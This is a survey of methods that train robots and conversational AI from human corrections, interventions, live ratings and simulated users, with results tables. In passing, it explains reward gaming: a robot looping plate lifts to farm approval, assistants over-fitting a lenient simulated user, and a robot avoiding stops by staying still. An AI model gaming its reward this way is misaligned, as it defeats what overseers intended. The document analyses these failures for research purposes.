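A person who stops a robot to correct it has also identified a moment when something was wrong. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) examined the preferences contained in 876 such corrections. The corrections came from an earlier study in which 120 people watched a robot arm pick up and place objects, and could interrupt it and show it a better path.

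The researchers tested two hypotheses about the time before an interruption. In the first, the person's opinion of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until they step in, so each moment is worse than the one before. In the second, their opinion rises to a peak and then drops. Nobody recorded when the peak occurred, so the method alternates between estimating when it occurred and refitting the scores.

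They also compared the corrected path with the path the robot had planned to follow. Both paths begin at the moment of interruption, so they are close to a matched pair, and no reset is needed because the robot never carried out the rest of its plan. The person never saw the rest of the plan either, so their preference for the correction is an assumption, though usually a plausible one.

The study had two tests. In the first, the model had to infer where the person wanted the object to go, and the error was the KL divergence between its guess and a target centred on the true position. In the second, it had to predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The initial experiments, which the researchers used to choose their settings, gave these results for neural-network models:

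| Source of preferences | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall, neighbouring moments | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Steady fall, all pairs of moments | 0.216 | 1.14 seconds |
| Peak and drop, neighbouring moments | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |
| Peak and drop, all pairs of moments | 0.500 | 1.20 seconds |
| Correction against plan, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
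| Correction against plan, whole path | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |

Comparing the correction with the plan point by point was best for finding the goal, and the steady fall was best for predicting the interruption. A combination of the two was among the best on both tests in the final comparison, and it did not do significantly worse with people whose corrections were not in its training data. Comparing neighbouring moments worked better than comparing all pairs, which suggests that an interruption reflects the last few changes more than the whole run.

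Surprisingly, the steady fall did better than the peak and drop. A robot that picks up the right glass and then carries it towards the wrong cupboard has surely done something well first, and the 2022 raters would have marked it. But the tasks here were short, and the peak model also had to estimate when things started to go wrong.

Both tests were also easier than real use. Training used the true goals, so the first result doesn't show that a robot could work out what people want without labelled examples. Every run in the second test contained an interruption, so the model had to predict only when it would come, not whether one would. Wang and Fitzgerald leave training a policy on the learned scores to future work, so we don't know whether a robot that learned from these preferences would need fewer corrections.

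*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) does train an agent on preferences from interventions, but those preferences cover predicted future steps instead of past ones. The method predicts where the agent would have gone if it had repeated its action for the next few steps, and assumes that the person would have made the same correction at each step. Predicting further ahead covers more of the dangerous states that the agent might reach, but makes that assumption less reliable.

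### Turning live scores into comparisons

Some methods ask people to score an agent continuously while it acts, and these scores can be turned into comparisons between nearby moments. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) takes a short window of consecutive segments, compares the scores of every pair in it, and then moves the window along. If two scores differ by less than a set amount, the pair counts as a tie. For example, if that amount is 1.5, segments scoring 6 and 7 tie, and a segment scoring 9 beats both. A preference model then learns from these pairs in the usual way.

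The short window should reduce the effect of a rater becoming stricter or more generous over the session, since two scores given a few seconds apart probably reflect much the same standard. It doesn't help when a rater reacts late and assigns the score for a dropped glass to the next segment.

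## Ratings, corrections and other feedback without pairs

Pref-GUIDE turns live scores into comparisons, but earlier methods trained agents on the scores directly. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. A model learns to predict the signal for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. The person judges one attempt on its own, so the method doesn't need a second attempt, which a robot can't go back and make.

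### Three meanings of "good"

A learning algorithm has to treat human feedback as a specific quantity, and the choice of quantity can change what the agent learns. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes methods that treat feedback as a reward, as a long-run value, or as an advantage over the agent's usual behaviour.

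Suppose a robot has one plate to clear and time for ten actions. The trainer presses "good" (+1) when the robot lifts the plate, and again when it puts the plate in the sink. If the robot puts the plate back on the table, the trainer does nothing.

If each press is a reward, the robot should collect as many as possible. Clearing the plate earns 2 points, but lifting it and putting it back five times earns 5, so the robot learns to keep lifting it and putting it back. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, note that such loops were common in earlier research.

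If each press is a long-run value, it already reflects what should happen next, so the robot doesn't add presses together. Instead, it takes the action with the highest predicted signal in its current situation, as TAMER does. With the plate in its gripper, the robot uses the sink, because the predicted signal is 1 for the sink and 0 for the table.

If each press is an advantage, it measures how much better the action was than what the robot usually does in that situation:

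```
advantage = value of this action
          - average value of the agent's usual actions here
```

A positive signal makes the action more likely, so this robot also learns to use the sink. But the results can differ once the trainer takes success for granted and stops pressing. If the algorithm records silence as zero, the average signal for using the sink is only 0.25 after 10 presses and 30 silences. If the trainer once gave 0.5 for leaving a plate on the counter, the robot switches to the counter under the value reading. Under the advantage reading, a zero means the action was no better or worse than usual, so it changes nothing and the robot keeps using the sink.

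MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on what the agent usually does. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells, by scoring each of its steps from −50 to 50. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves so that in the last of three episodes it always took a longer detour around the cells than necessary. The first step of the detour got an average score of 9.8 if the dog had previously walked straight through the cells, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the shortest route around them.

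Individual scores varied a lot, but people clearly gave more credit for the same step when it was an improvement. Advantages behave the same way. Suppose dropping a plate is worth 0, putting it back is worth 4 and putting it in the sink is worth 10. Putting it back then has an advantage of about 4 for a robot that nearly always drops plates, and about −6 for one that nearly always uses the sink.

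MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH, on this reading. It uses the person's signal in place of the advantage in a standard policy-gradient update:

```
change in policy = learning rate × signal × ∇ ln π(action|state)
```

They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer taught in stages. It failed to go back and forth because, after learning about the cylinder, it had forgotten some of what it had learned about the ball. The other behaviour required the trainer to reinforce a long series of past actions at once, which TAMER doesn't allow. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use the method, so the results are weak evidence of how well a novice would do.

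*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to Deep COACH, which learned from raw images in the game Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that the original COACH can settle on poor behaviour under all three kinds of feedback, including advantages. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

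### Slow reactions and shifting scales

People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. The wheeled robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it took 6 to 24 more actions before the feedback arrived. TAMER spread each signal evenly over the actions in that window. COACH assigned each signal to the action six steps earlier and gave gradually less credit to actions before that.

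A separate button gave a signal of +4, with credit that took almost four minutes to fade by half. The trainer used it after leading the robot to the cylinder with the ball, to reinforce the whole approach. The button is convenient when everything the robot did was good, but it would also reinforce any mistakes along the way.

Feedback can also mislead a robot when the trainer changes its scale. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, giving many rapid presses that added up to a large signal. They then trained it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were in view, it correctly stayed still, and they rewarded it with a single press. That was much less than TAMER had predicted, so its estimate for staying still fell and the robot moved forward. COACH avoids this problem because any positive signal makes the action more likely.

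Trainers also tend to give fewer signals as training goes on. They may be tired, or they may see no need to praise what the agent now does reliably. Zhang and colleagues describe some trainers who mostly reward, some who mostly punish, and some who hardly respond. In one study, telling trainers that the agent would take silence as approval or as disapproval changed what their silence meant.

Comparisons avoid some of this, because the rater judges each clip against the one beside it. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a score depends on an unstated standard in the rater's mind, often based on the agent's recent behaviour. They also describe reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve showing how well things are going at each moment. The person can pause and go back, so reaction time matters much less, but the height of the curve still depends on a personal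 scale.

### Learning from one label at a time

The simplest rating scale has only two labels, "desirable" and "undesirable". In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on such labels without a separate preference model. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

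KTO starts with how far training has changed the probability of an output, the same log ratio that appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) writes out the full objective, which amounts to this for a single output:

```
r = ln( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) )

loss if desirable   = weight × [ 1 - σ( β × (r - z) ) ]
loss if undesirable = weight × [ 1 - σ( β × (z - r) ) ]
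```

The reference point *z* is the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. Training makes desirable outputs more likely relative to *z* and undesirable ones less likely. The two kinds of output can have different weights, which helps when one kind is rare.

Suppose β and the weights are 1, *z* is 0.2, and an output has become about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start, so *r* is 1. The loss is 0.31 if the label is "desirable" and 0.69 if it is "undesirable".

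This curve is steepest where *r* equals *z*. When they differ by 5, the slope is nearly 40 times smaller, so an output far from the reference point has little effect on training. When a label strongly contradicts the policy, this limits the damage if the label is wrong, but the policy also learns little if it is right. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, makes its largest corrections for surprising answers.

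Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO by splitting each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable output. KTO did as well as DPO or better on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even though it didn't use the pairings. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. Splitting the pairs isolates the effect of the training method, but most of these labels came from comparisons, and people who label outputs one at a time might be less consistent.

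Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves conclude that no single loss is best in every setting. KTO is attractive for robots because it doesn't subtract one attempt's score from another's, so the attempts can start in different states. But an easy start can still make a "desirable" label more likely, just as it can decide which attempt wins a comparison.

### HAPO: labels from interventions

An intervention supplies labels without a separate labelling session. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, argue that matched pairs of actions are hard to collect on robots because physical interactions can't be undone. Their method, HAPO, therefore adapts KTO to single actions.

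In HAPO, a vision-language-action model first learns from demonstrations, then attempts the task while a person watches and takes over with a hand controller when the robot gets into trouble. HAPO labels the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable, and the person's corrections and the robot's other actions as desirable. Each training batch contains 50% demonstration actions, 25% corrections and 25% undesirable actions, so that the corrections still influence training even though there are few of them.

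KTO needs another adjustment because the model chooses each movement from a list of discrete tokens. Two tokens may stand for almost the same movement or for very different ones, and their probabilities don't show which. HAPO therefore measures the physical distance between the recorded action and the one the model now predicts, and divides it by the total for the batch to get *w*:

```
weight if desirable   = 1 - exp( -β_D × w )
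weight if undesirable = exp( -β_U × w )
```

If both constants are set to 5 for illustration, a desirable action has a weight of 0.39 when *w* is 0.1 and 0.95 when *w* is 0.6. For an undesirable action, the weights at the same values of *w* are 0.61 and 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on good actions that the model gets wrong and bad actions that it nearly repeats.

Xia and colleagues tested HAPO on four simulated tasks, with 50 intervention runs per task. They also changed the object positions, background or textures and retrained with 20 intervention runs and 20 demonstrations. A real robot had to fit a square piece onto a stick, with 20 intervention runs and 20 test trials per condition. The table gives average success rates.

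| Method | Simulated tasks | Simulated, changed scenes | Real task | Real task, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 21.3% | 65% | 20% |
| Imitation with corrections added | 39.0% | 22.7% | 65% | 15% |
| Imitation with extra weight on corrections | 39.5% | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |
| DPO with artificial pairs | 37.0% | 14.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Preferences between runs | 41.5% | 19.3% | 75% | 35% |
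| KTO | 44.5% | 24.0% | not tested | not tested |
| HAPO | 48.0% | 28.0% | 85% | 47% |

(The paper prints 43.5% for KTO on the simulated tasks, but its four results average 44.5%.)

HAPO had the highest average in every column, but the evidence for its reweighting is weak. Its lead over plain KTO in the simulated tasks is 3.5 points and comes almost entirely from one task. If each simulated result comes from 50 trials, its standard error is about 7 points. HAPO's advantage over imitation on the real robot is larger and also appeared on two other real tasks, where HAPO succeeded 90% and 100% of the time, compared with 65% and 85% for imitation with corrections.

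The comparison with DPO doesn't show that single labels are better than real pairs, because DPO's rejected actions were the model's own predictions with random noise added and didn't resemble the robot's mistakes. The method that learned preferences between runs, using GRAPE's run-level objective, is a better test because it took its good and bad examples from the same interventions. HAPO beat it on average in all four columns.

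HAPO requires demonstrations good enough to train a policy that can attempt the task, and a person who can finish the task by remote control when the policy fails. It doesn't require an external numerical reward.

### OHP-RL: the rejected action as half of a pair

When a person takes over from the robot, the same state has two actions, the one the robot was about to take and the one the person took instead. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores both as a preference. This gives a matched pair without a reset, as with a corrected path and the path the robot had planned. Still, no one can compare the two outcomes, because of the irreversibility that Xia and colleagues describe.

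OHP-RL combines these preferences with ordinary reinforcement learning. A learned value function *Q* estimates the future reward from each action, and a second network, the gate *g*, decides how much the person's preference should count in each state:

```
target for g(s) = σ( Q(s, person's action)
                   - Q(s, robot's current action) )

preference loss = g(s) × ( distance to the person's action
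                         - distance to the rejected action )
```

Both distances are measured from the action the policy would take now. If the person's action has an estimated value of 0.8 and the robot's has 0.3, the target is 0.62. If training later reverses those estimates, the target falls to 0.38. Training pushes the gate towards zero in states without interventions, so that a correction near the bell or the ball doesn't affect behaviour elsewhere.

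In the tests, a real robot arm had to press a bell from above without tipping it over, push a ball, and move a sandbag that changed shape in its grip. The success rates are for the final policies, acting without help.

| Method | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of corrections | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with corrections as extra data | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Reinforcement learning with a pull towards the corrections | 100% | 46% | 66% |
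| Preferences from interventions, no task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Preferences from interventions, used only in the value estimates | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

OHP-RL had a clear lead only on the ball task. On the sandbag task, the method that pulled the policy towards the corrections did almost as well. But when the supervisor only moved the arm out of danger, instead of back towards a good path, that method fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL fell from 68% to 52%. Supervisors may therefore be able to give rougher corrections with OHP-RL, though it still did better with precise ones.

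Mo and colleagues also found that the method depends on a reward that doesn't come from the interventions. A network that recognises success from camera images gives the robot 1 point for finishing the task. Without the part of training that uses this reward, success on the bell task fell to 34%. An intervention shows which action the person preferred at a difficult moment, but most of a run contains no interventions, and there the robot can learn only from the reward.

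The success detector can be wrong. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that such a detector can only reject the kinds of failure its training examples cover. They cite an experiment in which optimising a policy against a fixed learned reward made the robot succeed more often but also handle the wrong object more often.

### Corrections and success labels in π\*0.6

In *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a person labels each run as a success or failure, and in some runs an expert is also ready to take over and correct the robot. The model, from the company Physical Intelligence, learned to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes.

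The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty if the run fails. A value function learns to predict the total from any point, which for successful runs is minus the number of steps left. Suppose it expects a robot to need 100 more steps. Ten steps later, it expects 80. The robot has saved ten steps:

```
advantage = -10 + (-80) - (-100) = 10
```

If it had dropped the cup during those ten steps and now needed 130 more, the advantage would be −40.

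The method, called RECAP, then trains the policy to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, each with a text label that marks its advantage as positive or negative. Human corrections are always labelled positive, whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that experts correct well. At test time, the robot acts with the label set to positive. Freeform Preference Learning uses learned scores in much the same way.

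Practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and cut failures by about half, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations for the task. Final success rates were above 90% on most tasks. On shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 runs each, without corrections, raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test without corrections, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 runs, it succeeded 97% of the time.

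Box assembly used corrections. Each of two rounds included 600 runs without help and 360 with an expert ready to intervene. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second, and the robot folded and labelled boxes successfully about 90% of the time. Amin and colleagues didn't repeat this test without the corrections, so it is unknown how much the corrections contributed. The laundry results show that success labels and practice can improve a policy a lot without corrections, at least when the starting policy is competent.

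The researchers are cautious about corrections because taking over disrupts the run, experts don't always correct equally well, and a takeover is a poor way to teach subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. People also have to reset the scene. At five minutes per run, the 1,920 box-assembly runs would take 160 hours of robot time.

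### What the supervisor has to do

The person's work differs a good deal between these methods.

| Method | When the person works | Skill needed | What else training needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, COACH | While the agent practises | Fast, steady judgement | Useful behaviour to approve of |
| KTO | Afterwards | Judging one output | A reasonably good starting policy |
| HAPO | Throughout each intervention run | Remote control | Demonstrations |
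| OHP-RL | While the robot practises | Remote control, but rough corrections can help | Demonstrations and a success detector |
| RECAP | During some runs, and to label every outcome | Expert remote control for corrections | Demonstrations and resets |

A supervisor watching for mistakes has to pay attention even when nothing is going wrong. They may watch a robot clear nine glasses safely, then look away before it drops the tenth. If they miss the mistake, HAPO counts the actions that led to it as desirable. RECAP is less exposed to such lapses because a person can still mark the run as a failure after watching the recording.

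An emergency stop requires less skill than a takeover, since anyone can press a button. But it doesn't show what the robot should have done instead, and a robot that learned only from stops could avoid them all by staying still. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend stops only as a supplement to other feedback, partly because stops are rare.

### Late, misplaced and unnecessary corrections

Suppose a robot grips a wine glass badly, carries it for two seconds, and tilts it. The supervisor takes over as the glass starts to slip. At 20 actions a second, the rate at which Xia and colleagues recorded their real demonstrations, the bad grip came 40 actions before the takeover. HAPO's window covers only the last ten actions, so the grip counts as desirable. The robot's attempt to steady the glass may count as undesirable, even though it was a good response to the slip.

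A longer window would include the grip but also penalise more steps that didn't contribute to the failure. To limit this, HAPO exempts the gripper command from the penalty, because the right and wrong actions often have the gripper in the same open or closed position. Methods that infer preferences from the timing of corrections try to estimate when the trouble began, which would be better than a fixed window if the estimates are accurate.

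RECAP's value function can in principle detect the bad grip itself, if enough similar grips in its training data ended in failure. But if the supervisor saves the glass and the run counts as a success, the bad grip appears only to have added time to the run. After training on many skilled rescues, the value function may score a slipping glass as a minor delay.

Supervisors also take over when they don't need to. If the glass is an heirloom, its owner may grab the controls as soon as the robot reaches for it. HAPO then labels a safe approach as undesirable, and enough of these labels could make the robot hesitate around glasses. OHP-RL's gate can weaken the correction if the robot's own action has a high estimated value. But the robot never completed that action, so the estimate has to come from similar situations in which nobody intervened, and there are none if the owner always intervenes.

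## Live conversation, speech and web tasks

A person supervising a robot arm is mostly outside the task, but in a conversation the person judging the agent is often also talking to it, and is therefore part of its environment. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) treat the user this way in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, where the user's reply to each answer determines the next state the assistant faces. Rerunning an exchange from the same state would mean restoring the user as well as the text.

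Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, call restoring the text of a conversation "trivially achievable", but returning the user to their earlier state is harder. Suppose someone asks for a dinner menu, gets three courses that all contain meat, and replies that one guest is vegetarian. If the assistant had first asked about the guests, the user's second message would have been different. If a researcher has the same person start over with another assistant, that person will probably mention the vegetarian guest straight away, which gives the second assistant an easier task.

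A user who talks to two assistants in turn starts the second conversation remembering the first, even if the order is random. Using a different person for each assistant avoids this, but the two people may differ in patience, knowledge and what they want.

### When the preferred answer leads to a worse conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give an example in which a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One model immediately writes code that also converts the text to lower case and drops common words such as "the". Another model first asks what the user needs. An AI judge scoring the two replies for helpfulness prefers the code. But the user didn't want the extra steps, and the final code is wrong even after a correction. The conversation that began with questions ends with code that passes every test.

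Some illustrative numbers show how the preference can reverse. Judged on its own, the code scores 2 and the question scores 1. If the code guesses the user's wishes correctly, which happens 30% of the time, the whole conversation is worth 3. If it guesses wrongly, the conversation is worth 0. Asking first always leads to a conversation worth 2. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives:

```
P(code preferred), first replies only  = σ( 2 - 1 ) = 0.73

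P(code preferred), whole conversations = 0.3 × σ( 3 - 2 )

+ 0.7 × σ( 0 - 2 ) = 0.30
```

With these values, asking is better on average only if the guess would be right less than two thirds of the time. An assistant that always asks would therefore waste the time of people whose requests were clear.

### Comparing one turn at a time

The simplest option is to keep comparing single answers, but throughout a real conversation. Suh and colleagues had 283 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with help from two anonymous assistants. At every turn, for at least five turns, participants saw both assistants' answers side by side and chose the one from which the conversation would continue. Because both answers followed the same conversation history, each choice was a matched comparison by a real user, who didn't have to repeat anything.

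In this design, the conversation doesn't continue from the rejected answer, so a participant who rejects a clarifying question never finds out whether it would have helped. Telling raters to consider the rest of the conversation doesn't fully solve this, because they would have to predict both their own reply and the assistant's response to it.

### Comparing whole conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) compares complete conversations instead. In the main experiment, a teacher model explains a topic to a student model. The teacher isn't told at the start how the student prefers to learn, for example through discussion rather than lectures. Google's Gemini Ultra then picks the better of two lessons.

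MTPO trains a model to predict which of two conversations the judge will prefer, rather than scoring each conversation separately. It then trains the teacher against itself, with a reward that depends on the predicted chance that one of the teacher's conversations beats another. The aim is a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. Such a policy can exist even when preferences are circular.

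When the teacher had 770 million parameters, Gemini Ultra rated the best version of MTPO above a model trained on single-turn comparisons 72.3% of the time. Much of that advantage came from the algorithm. When Lang and colleagues used an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model for both, training on whole conversations beat training on single turns only 54.8% of the time. It won the same comparison 82% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, so the benefit of judging whole conversations ranged from slight to large.

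MTPO also did well on a task with a known reward, in which a car dealer negotiates a price. MTPO trained on preference data got an average reward of 58.6, compared with 58.4 for training directly on the sale price and 53.2 for the Bradley-Terry version.

These experiments had no human students or raters. With people, the teaching task would be hard to repeat, because a student who has just understood the periodic table can't learn it for the first time again. Each comparison of whole conversations would need two students, or one who already knows the material. It would also produce only one judgment for perhaps ten turns, without showing which turn made the difference.

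### Restarting from the middle of a conversation

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, compares two continuations of the same conversation. The current model talks to a simulated user for up to five turns. The software picks one of the model's turns at random, returns to that point, has the model answer again, and lets the new conversation run to the end. A reward model scores both conversations, and training adjusts the policy to satisfy this equation as closely as possible:

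```
(1/η) × [ ln( π(y1|s) / π_old(y1|s) )
        - ln( π(y2|s) / π_old(y2|s) ) ]
      = score of conversation 1 - score of conversation 2
```

Here *s* is the shared part of the conversation, *y*1 and *y*2 are the two answers that follow it, and η sets how far the policy moves. As in direct preference optimisation (DPO), the *Z* term cancels because both answers follow the same *s*. If the conversations score 3.0 and 1.8 and η is 1, the odds of the first answer over the second should rise by a factor of exp(1.2), or about 3.3. A good answer may sometimes score low because of how the user happens to reply, but the difference in scores is correct on average.

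The shared part should come from the current model's own conversations. A model trained only on another model's stored histories learns to continue conversations it would not have had, and isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. Gao and colleagues built REFUEL on REBEL, a single-answer method. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original 8-billion-parameter model.

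| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn of stored conversations | 51.2% | 46.8% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| REBEL, any turn, stored histories | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REBEL, last turn, the model's own histories | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
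| Larger model (70 billion parameters), no extra training | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

REFUEL combines the model's own histories with training at every turn, and from the third turn on it did better than methods with only one of these. Its lead over the much larger model in the last two turns is less certain, because each figure comes from 500 test conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points. The larger model is still better on average.

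In a second test, the user's messages came from existing datasets and, like the replayed instructions in DeepMind's simulated house, stayed the same whatever the model said. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model on one dataset, and the best alternative won 80.2%. To let the user respond to the model after a restart, Gao and colleagues needed a second language model to play the user.

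### Simulating the user

*CollabLLM* makes the simulated user central to the method. For each candidate answer, a language model plays out several possible continuations of the conversation, and the answer's reward is the average result:

```
reward for an answer = average over simulated continuations of
  [ task success - length penalty + rating of the interaction ]
```

Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and the computation required. The researchers used these rewards for reinforcement learning and to form preference pairs for DPO, with the simulation replacing a human rater.

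On coding tasks, 9.3% of the original 8-billion-parameter model's final programs passed their tests. One version of this training raised that to 13.0%, while prompting the original model to ask questions raised it to 11.0%. Wu and colleagues then randomly assigned each of 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants, so nobody had to repeat a conversation. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model.

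The training also made the model ask some unnecessary clarifying questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3%, but answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%.

Suh and colleagues found a less encouraging result with a similar kind of simulator. They trained assistants identically except for the simulated user, then tested them in the side-by-side study. Participants preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing language model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages to chatbots won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing model.

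The role-playing user was probably too easy to satisfy. With that user, the two assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the simulator based on real messages, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9, while the other scored 82.5. This is over-optimisation again, except that the assistant adapted to the quirks of a simulated user instead of a preference model. Testing with a simulator that wasn't used in training can reveal the problem before people are involved.

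The two human studies differ in their models, rewards and instructions to participants, so they don't directly contradict each other. One especially relevant difference is that Wu and colleagues' participants rated the interaction and the finished document, while Suh and colleagues' participants chose between answers as they arrived. Choosing immediately may have disadvantaged assistants whose answers helped only later.

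### How simulated users differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with real people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They had 451 people play the customers, then ran the same tasks and the same agent with 31 language models as customers. A program can restore the airline's database after each conversation, but a person would remember the task, so the researchers recruited three separate groups of people to get three conversations per task.

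The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. Real customers wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o when it played the customer. They were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to give their details upfront and rarely blamed the agent when something went wrong. An agent trained with these simulators would get little practice with impatient or vague customers.

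The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Models with greater general ability weren't reliably more realistic. Prompting one model to behave more like the people in the study made some features more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

Four models that other teams had trained to simulate people did not close the gap either. One of them, UserLM-8B, scored 62.0, although it had learned from real chatbot users much as Suh and colleagues' simulator had. Zhou and colleagues think these models struggled to follow the complicated instructions for each customer. A simulator that works for open-ended chat may therefore work poorly for flight booking.

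Automated checks of the result were not a good substitute for human judgment either. The benchmark checks whether the final database matches the expected one. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check successful. Some may have accepted a different solution, or counted the agent's correct refusal of a request as a success.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, describing simulated users as an effective, low-cost substitute for people in testing assistants. Both positions are compatible with the procedure Zhou and colleagues recommend, which is to test widely with simulators, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and check that the ranking of agents stays the same. Training with simulators calls for more caution than testing with them, because the assistant has many more chances to find the simulator's errors.

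### Speech, where silence is also an action

In a written chat, the model waits for a complete message before it answers. Many spoken systems, called half-duplex, do the same. A full-duplex system listens while it speaks, so it has to handle people who pause, interrupt or talk over it. It also has to recognise backchannels, such as "mm-hm", which people use to show attention without asking for a turn. According to *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), a common test called Full-Duplex-Bench covers pauses, backchannels, turn-taking and interruptions.

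The difference is partly how often the model makes a decision. *D2* (2026) converts a half-duplex model into a full-duplex one that processes sound in chunks as short as 80 to 100 milliseconds. That is 600 to 750 chunks a minute, and the model can speak or stay silent in each one. The same words can be a good or bad reply depending on whether the model starts saying them before the user has finished.

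Recordings that capture this timing are scarce. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) concludes that models can learn it directly only from recordings with the two speakers on separate, time-aligned channels, and that an hour of these costs roughly ten times as much as an hour of ordinary speech data. *DialogueSidon* (2026) notes that Fisher, a collection of telephone calls, has 2,000 hours, while leading speech generators are trained on millions. To get more data, it separates the speakers in recorded conversations found on the internet.

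Even a perfect recording is of limited use for making matched pairs. Suppose a caller pauses for half a second in the middle of a sentence. A program can play the recording up to the pause twice, having the model wait in one version and start talking in the other. Both versions begin from the same state, so a rater can fairly judge the decision to interrupt. But the recorded caller then finishes the sentence as though nothing had happened, while a real one might stop or object. The recorded speech may therefore stay valid for only a fraction of a second, whereas a user's text message stays valid for the whole of the model's answer.

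*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) applies preference learning to full-duplex models, using feedback from AI instead of people. These models alternate between taking in a chunk of the user's speech and producing the next chunk of their own. At the chunk lengths in *D2*, a four-second utterance contains 40 to 50 chunks. Each preference covers a whole utterance, so it doesn't show whether the problem was the wording or starting 300 milliseconds too soon. Asking about content and timing separately, or having raters mark when an interruption happens, would make the feedback more specific.

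### Too fast to judge, or impossible to repeat

Side-by-side comparison can fail in live interaction for two unrelated reasons. The rater may be too slow to judge the behaviour as it happens, or there may be no second version of the interaction to compare it with.

| Situation | Can a rater keep up? | Can a second attempt start from the same state? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's answer to one prompt | Yes | Yes |
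| A simulated robot learning to hop | Often not | Yes |
| An agent buying a ticket on a live website | Usually | No |
| A phone call with a customer | Often not | No |

A rater can slow down a recorded call and replay an interruption before judging it, so the reaction delay that complicates live ratings no longer matters. But the recording contains only what the customer said to this assistant on this occasion. More calls would involve other customers with their own problems and moods, so comparing calls could mislead in the same way as comparing robots that started with different tables.

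### Computers and live websites

An agent that works on a computer often acts slowly enough for a person to follow, and much of its environment is easy to restore. If the agent works in a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, a snapshot can save the machine's disk and memory, including open programs and half-written documents. Any number of agents can then start from the same point.

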